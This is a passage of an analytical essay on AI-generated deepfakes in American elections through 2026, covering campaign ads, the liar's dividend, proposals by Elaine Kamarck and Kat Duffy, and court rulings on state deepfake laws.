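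The NRSC, the Republican committee that made the ad, said it had used AI to show Talarico "reading his own words" and had included a disclaimer. PolitiFact confirmed that the posts were real but the footage was not. The committee's defense is fair about the posts, but it doesn't address the remarks the ad added, such as the self-satisfied "So true." In Public Citizen's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, the advocacy group's co-president, Robert Weissman, complained that the AI label was "all but invisible."

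In June, a Trump-aligned group called Citizens for Sanity ran another ad, which showed Talarico in a dress, singing a version of "Favorite Things" about transgender children, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). Few viewers would have taken it for real footage. Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, also ran an AI ad. In CBS News' *James Talarico says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"*, Talarico accused Paxton of putting "words in my mouth" and said he would not use AI in his own advertising.

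The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted more than 220 ads with AI-generated material during the election cycle. Most didn't tell voters they used AI, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). The count may include ads that used AI only for a harmless background, so it isn't a count of deepfakes. Less than two weeks before the election, Dale Leal wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that the effect on voters was still unknown.

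Talarico won on November 3, and Republicans did badly across the country. Javaid (2026) states the verdict in the title, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, and notes that Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. His result shows that a candidate can win despite many AI ads, but the ads may still have lost him votes. We don't know how he would have done without them, and he was running in a good year for Democrats. The ads also came from known opponents, so they didn't test Kamarck's worst case of an untraceable fake just before the vote.

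Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try. Javaid (2026) reports in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. But tailoring added little in the persuasion experiments, which gives some reason to doubt that closer targeting will help much.

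### Whether the technology or the audience is the problem

Kat Duffy, who studies digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, disagreed with Kamarck's emphasis at their event in October 2024. Kamarck had begun her description of a "perfect storm" with the technology, but Duffy said the greatest threats were sociological. AI was unsettling people, she said, and they had no shared rules about when its use was acceptable.

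Duffy gave two examples from that year's campaigns. An anti-Republican group in North Carolina ran AI ads showing Mark Robinson, the party's candidate for governor, with something like 14 fingers, to make the joke obvious. In Indiana, a Republican ad altered the signs behind a Democratic candidate at a rally to show a message about banning gas stoves. It looked realistic, and the campaign only later added the disclosure that state law required. Duffy doubted that a disclosure would solve the problem, because we don't fully understand how people absorb a fake picture even when it is labeled as fake.

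Kamarck welcomed this view, telling the Council on Foreign Relations audience, "I love Kat's characterizing this as a sociological problem." Much of her own evidence fits it, since Pizzagate and the Springfield rumor spread without deepfakes. She added an example from the left. After a gunman shot at Trump in Pennsylvania in July 2024, people on social media claimed that Trump had staged the attack for sympathy. Kamarck asked why anyone staging a shooting would let an unskilled 20-year-old shoot at his head.

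She wants people to apply this common sense to every shocking story. It works well on absurd plots but much less well on plausible fakes. A president asking supporters to save their votes is not obviously absurd, and Talarico really had written the posts that his double read aloud. The technology matters more for believable fakes than it did in Pizzagate. Duffy herself thought fake audio was the most dangerous kind because listeners have the fewest clues to check.

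Duffy's other worry was the liar's dividend, the advantage a politician gains by dismissing real evidence as fake now that convincing fakes exist. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Bobby Chesney coined the term in 2018. Duffy's example was again Robinson, who blamed AI when CNN linked him to offensive comments on a pornographic website, although the comments came from a username he had used on several sites for years. Duffy argued that the denial shifted the debate from what the comments revealed about Robinson to whether he had written them. Robinson lost by nearly 15 points, but he was already behind in the polls, so the loss doesn't show whether the excuse helped.

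Experiments provide clearer evidence. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults stories about real political scandals, followed by made-up responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation won back some support, and did better than those who apologized or said nothing. The false claims worked against written reports but did little against video, and they didn't lower people's general trust in the media.

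So the dividend is real, at least in surveys, even when the politician lacks a good technical case. Video may not stay resistant to it, however, because the experiments took place before lifelike AI video became common. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that by September 2026 experts worried voters would start to doubt real footage as well as fall for fakes.

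The wider loss of trust began before any of this. Kamarck recalled a conspiracy theory that China had sent 40,000 Biden ballots to Arizona in 2020, which led people to examine ballots there for traces of bamboo. Duffy cited a poll from shortly before the 2024 election in which 37 percent of Americans expected to trust the result a lot, whoever won. Among Trump's supporters, 21 percent would trust it a lot if he lost, compared with 60 percent of Harris's supporters if she lost. Both sides can use AI, so a gap that large suggests the distrust has more to do with politics than with software, though the poll didn't measure how much AI has added.

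AI may help counter some false beliefs. Ahmed reports that in the Brennan Center's tests before the midterms, the same chatbots that were poor at spotting fakes consistently disputed conspiracy theories about elections.

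## The rules Kamarck proposes for campaigns, parties, platforms and government

In her 2018 Brookings paper, Kamarck gave campaigns and parties most of the responsibility for stopping dirty tricks because she doubted that government could do it. She wrote that Americans had long treated the internet as beyond the reach of law and that the Clinton administration's hands-off approach still prevailed. Older lawmakers also lacked technical knowledge, and the First Amendment strongly protects political speech. By 2024 she was asking more of technology companies and prosecutors, mostly in brief remarks at public events.

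### Campaigns and parties

Kamarck and Donna Brazile, a former DNC chair, wrote the resolution that went to the DNC's August 2018 meeting. It urged candidates to tell voters about any attack on the election "as soon as possible", unless this would interfere with an investigation. It also asked campaigns to help monitor and identify attacks.

Their main reason was speed. Campaign staff know at once that their candidate never said something, while investigators may need months. In *Protecting democracy requires action from all of us*, an opinion piece in The Hill that September, the two women offered Tom Downey as a model. In 2000 Downey was preparing to play George W. Bush in Al Gore's practice debates when a Bush campaign briefing book arrived in his mail. He told the FBI and the press, and someone else took over the role.

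Downey gave up an advantage, but he had a physical object that plainly belonged to the other side. An online rumor is harder to recognize as an attack. Still, in 2016 some volunteers who ran Facebook groups for Bernie Sanders noticed that anti-Clinton posts were coming from Macedonia and Albania. One of them, John Mattes, passed his findings to a political committee that supported Clinton, but not to her campaign. Another warned fellow Sanders supporters, some of whom called her a "Hillbot". Kamarck was right that people close to a campaign often see the trouble first, but they also need somewhere to report it and people willing to listen.

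Disclosure can also spread the lie. Duffy told the CFR audience that once the media report a rumor, it "becomes the truth in people's heads". A campaign could reduce this risk by exposing the fake accounts without repeating their story, though that won't work when the fake has already spread widely.

The resolution only urged campaigns to act. In June 2019 the state Democratic parties unanimously passed another, which pressed the DNC to do more, according to NDN's *ASDC Resolution on Protecting our Elections from Foreign Manipulation* (2019). Kamarck had already suggested tougher measures in her 2018 paper. Parties could withhold money from candidates who "sit idly by" while negative information about their opponents spreads, or the law could make it a crime not to report a dirty trick.

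"Negative information" is too broad, because it includes true attacks, which Kamarck regards as ordinary politics. A fair rule would have to cover only fabrications that the campaign knew about, and knowledge is hard to prove. The criminal version would also require a campaign that had helped create the trick to confess, and the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves.

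Kamarck trusts parties with this job because they are the only American institutions with a long-term interest in contesting and winning elections. She thinks this makes them a more moderating influence than groups that spend "dark money" from secret donors. She also wants the national parties to supply state parties with security technology, since a short-lived campaign is unlikely to buy it.

That second task suits parties well, because each one gains by protecting its own email. They have less reason to police tricks that hurt the other side. The Republican Senate committee, which would have to withhold the money, made the Talarico deepfake itself. The DNC has used AI too, though its 2024 parody of a song by Lara Trump was much less likely to fool anyone. Parties aren't necessarily more honest than anonymous groups, but they may be easier to hold accountable. The Republican committee put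 its name on the Talarico ad, so voters knew whom to blame.

### Platforms and AI companies

At both of her events in autumn 2024, Kamarck called for real-name registration, which would require a platform to know who is behind each account. When students asked how government could fight disinformation without violating free speech, she answered that "we need to know who says what." She argued that the police can't prosecute someone who incites violence or commits fraud if they can't find that person.

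American law strongly protects anonymous political speech. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, because the state required campaign literature to carry a name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled that this requirement violated the First Amendment. Kamarck's rule would be milder, because people could still post under a pseudonym if the company knew who they were. But someone who fears an employer or the government may not trust a company to keep their identity secret, and may decide not to post.

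South Korea tried something very similar in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify people's identities before letting them comment. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular services. The next year, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the requirement, having found no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts. In 2021, the court also struck down a separate real-name rule for comments on news sites during election campaigns.

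Foreign operators could also evade real-name registration by posing as Americans. Kamarck identified this weakness in 2018, after Claire Finkelstein of the University of Pennsylvania suggested federal licenses for foreign accounts that spend more than a certain amount on promotion. Kamarck replied that foreign operators would adopt American "covers", and regulators would have to work out who was really foreign. US prosecutors say the Internet Research Agency used the stolen identities of real Americans in 2016. Registration would work better against an American amateur, but it would have done little about Vance and Trump, who spread the Springfield rumor under their own names.

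Kamarck also wants algorithm audits, meaning independent checks of how a company's software selects, ranks or produces content. She didn't say what the auditors should measure or what would happen to a company that failed. The idea is workable, since the European Union already makes the largest platforms pay for yearly independent audits. However, Duffy pointed out that companies in the United States have free-speech rights of their own. A law that dictated how a platform ranks political posts would therefore be much harder to defend than one that only required the platform to disclose facts about the ranking. Those facts would still be useful, because they might show how much the software contributed to a rumor like the one about Springfield.

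She also wants to "demonetize" disinformation, because people will keep producing it as long as it makes money. Duffy objected that many content farms operate abroad, for instance on the Thailand-Myanmar border, and American police can't simply arrest the people who run them. Kamarck had called for international agreements at the Brookings event two weeks earlier, but such agreements need governments willing to enforce them. Duffy preferred to examine how platforms pay creators and to build shared tools so that a company that catches a bad actor can warn the others. Duffy's approach seems more promising than chasing each content farm, because the farms depend on platforms for their audience and much of their money.

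### Defamation, fraud and the Alex Jones case

Kamarck said in 2024 that the country doesn't need many new AI-specific laws, because existing law covers defamation and fraud. West agreed but said prosecutors' offices lack people who can trace digital crimes.

Kamarck's main example is the Sandy Hook families' lawsuit against Alex Jones, which shows that a person who profits from a lie can face ruinous damages. She said the court fined him hundreds of millions of dollars, but these were damages rather than fines. Juries in Connecticut and Texas together awarded the families about $1 billion, and the Connecticut judge added about $473 million in punitive damages.

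It is a poor model for an election, though. The massacre happened in 2012, the families sued in 2018, and the juries reached their verdicts in 2022. Judges had already found Jones liable by default because he failed to hand over evidence, so the juries decided only how much he owed. He filed for bankruptcy, and three years after the verdicts the families had collected almost nothing.

A candidate would also face a harder legal test than an ordinary citizen. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials who sue for defamation have had to show clearly that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Supreme Court later extended this test to other public figures. A deepfake's maker usually knows the words are invented, so he or she may be easier to sue than the test suggests. But the test protects most people who share the fake because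 they believe it.

The bigger problem is that legal action is slow. Kamarck wrote in 2018 that by the time law enforcement acts, "the election may well be over". The jury in the fake Biden call case reached its verdict 17 months after the primary. A lawsuit can compensate a candidate and might deter future deception, but it can't undo an election loss.

Kamarck recognized that satire creates gray areas. An Austrian woman at one of her talks had described a satirical magazine whose stories later appeared as fact in newspapers elsewhere in Europe. Kamarck suggested starting with the consequences, because hurting someone's feelings is probably not a crime but injuring them may be. This approach helps with Pizzagate, where a man fired a gun, but gives no guidance on a fake that loses a candidate 2,000 votes without physically hurting anyone.

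### Federal and state rules in late 2026

Federal rules cover only part of the problem. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use one. The ruling doesn't apply to videos on social media.

The FCC also proposed making broadcasters disclose any use of AI in political ads. The law firm Pillsbury objected that the rule would cover an ad that used AI only to adjust the contrast, whereas most state laws apply only to deceptive uses. The commission didn't adopt the rule before the 2024 election.

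In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission rejected a petition from Public Citizen for a rule on deepfakes. It said its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied whatever technology a campaign used. But that ban mainly stops candidates and their agents from falsely claiming to speak for an opponent, so it doesn't cover many of the independent groups that might make a deepfake.

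States have gone further, and their laws have faced challenges in court. In 2023 Minnesota made it a crime to spread a deepfake of a candidate without consent in the 90 days before an election, if the aim is to hurt the candidate or influence the result. A 2024 amendment bars candidates convicted under the law from holding office. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", challenged the law with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. He had used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in a parody campaign ad, and she had shared the ad.

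To defend the law, the state submitted an expert statement by a professor on the dangers of deepfakes. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the statement cited an article that ChatGPT had invented. The judge threw out the statement but still declined to block the law.

A federal appeals court agreed in February 2026, without deciding whether the law violates the First Amendment. It held that Kohls couldn't sue because the law didn't cover a video labeled as parody. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, which undercut her claim of urgency. In a petition for rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that whether the law covers a video depends only on how realistic it is, with no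 exception for parody. The objection is serious, because the word "parody" appeared in the video's title, not in the video itself, and people can easily copy a clip without its title. The court refused to rehear the case. The social media company X has challenged the law separately.

California lost more clearly. One of its 2024 laws, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deceptive election material. Judge John Mendez ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. The other, AB 2839, banned deceptive AI content in election communications for 120 days before a vote. Mendez struck it down in August 2025 on free-speech grounds. He accepted that deepfakes might threaten elections but wrote that California "cannot preemptively sterilize political content" (The Washington Times, 2025). He thought the state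 should have relied more on fact-checking and replies. He also found that the disclaimer California wanted on parodies would "kill the joke", according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). California appealed, and both sides filed briefs in early 2026.

Disclosure rules are milder than bans, but courts can block them too. Ambarian (2026) explains in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* that Montana's law required disclosures on deepfake campaign material. A political committee had altered photographs of candidates in its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns, and three candidates complained. In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters stopped the state from enforcing the law against that committee and its treasurer, though Montana can still enforce it against everyone else. She agreed that protecting elections is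 a compelling interest but found the law too broad, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

Indiana's law also relies on disclosure and lets candidates sue if they are shown in an unlabeled fake. The altered rally signs Duffy described, from an ad in Indiana's 2024 race for governor, were much like the Montana flyers. The Montana ruling doesn't bind courts in Indiana, but a campaign there could make the same argument. Labels may have little effect anyway. In experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, many people who watched a deepfake confession still treated the speaker as guilty despite a warning that the video was fake.

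Laws against sexual deepfakes are easier to defend than laws against political ones. When Kamarck praised Minnesota in 2024 for fining people who make deepfakes, her example was someone's head on a nude body, not a fake political speech. In May 2026 Minnesota's legislature banned AI "nudification", with only one vote against. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, but a judge twice refused to halt the law, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). A speaker on MPR News (2026) thought Minnesota had a stronger case than California because California had restricted political speech.

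The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission argued that federal law already displaces some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state laws. None of the main attempts had become a statute by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

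The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including outside audits. It would keep state rules for people who use AI, so state laws against spreading election deepfakes would probably survive. But a state that wanted to audit AI companies, as Kamarck suggests, might not be able to. That could change, because Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, now wants to let states keep rules that protect people more than the federal ones do.

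### Election officials and voters

Kamarck doesn't expect the law to work quickly, so her short-term answer is to "flood the airwaves with truth". She praised Michigan's secretary of state for stamping "false" on a false post about voting and sending it back out. Arizona offered tours of its voting centers and live video of the count. Its secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, called for "radical transparency", according to The Harvard Crimson (2024).

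This depends on voters trusting the officials. When an audience member pointed out that some secretaries of state had denied the 2020 result, Kamarck said there were only about six, mostly in uncompetitive states. She also recommended local messengers. During the pandemic, she said, pastors and neighborhood politicians helped raise vaccination rates among Black Americans who distrusted national authorities.

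Duffy suggested "prebunking", which means warning people about a kind of falsehood before they meet it, and there is good evidence that it works. John Carey, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2025) tested it in the United States and Brazil and found that explaining election security in advance increased confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed YouTube users short videos about common manipulation techniques. Viewers became about 5 percent better at recognizing the techniques, which is a modest gain, but the videos are cheap to show to millions of people.

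Kamarck also supports news literacy courses, such as those developed at Stony Brook University, which teach students to check a story's sources and whether the newspaper exists. When someone from the Australian embassy asked in September 2024 whether digital literacy programs slow disinformation, she said, "We don't know that yet."

A later trial by Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), with about 13,500 teenagers in the Indian state of Bihar, had more encouraging results. Those who took classes on health misinformation became better at telling true claims from false ones. The improvement was still there four months later and extended to political claims the course hadn't covered. However, the course took several classroom sessions, and the trial didn't test whether students could spot a deepfake.

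One of Kamarck's examples of what common sense can do involves Damar Hamlin, a football player whose heart stopped during a game. Conspiracy theorists said that he had died and that a body double had replaced him. Kamarck asks how a double could play professional football without anyone noticing.

But her version of the story contains a plausible mistake that listeners couldn't catch with common sense alone. She said the anti-vaccine film *Died Suddenly* came out after Hamlin's collapse and featured it. Listeners would have to look up the dates to learn that the film came out in November 2022, before Hamlin collapsed in January 2023.

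A good fake recording poses the same difficulty. Kamarck advised people to look for visual errors, but those are becoming rarer. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues reviewed 56 studies and found that people identified deepfakes correctly only about 56 percent of the time, not clearly better than guessing. Kamarck's simplest advice, to stop and think before forwarding anything outrageous, is more useful. Waiting a day gives the candidate time to respond and reporters time to check, but a voter who hears the recording on the way to the polls can't wait that long.
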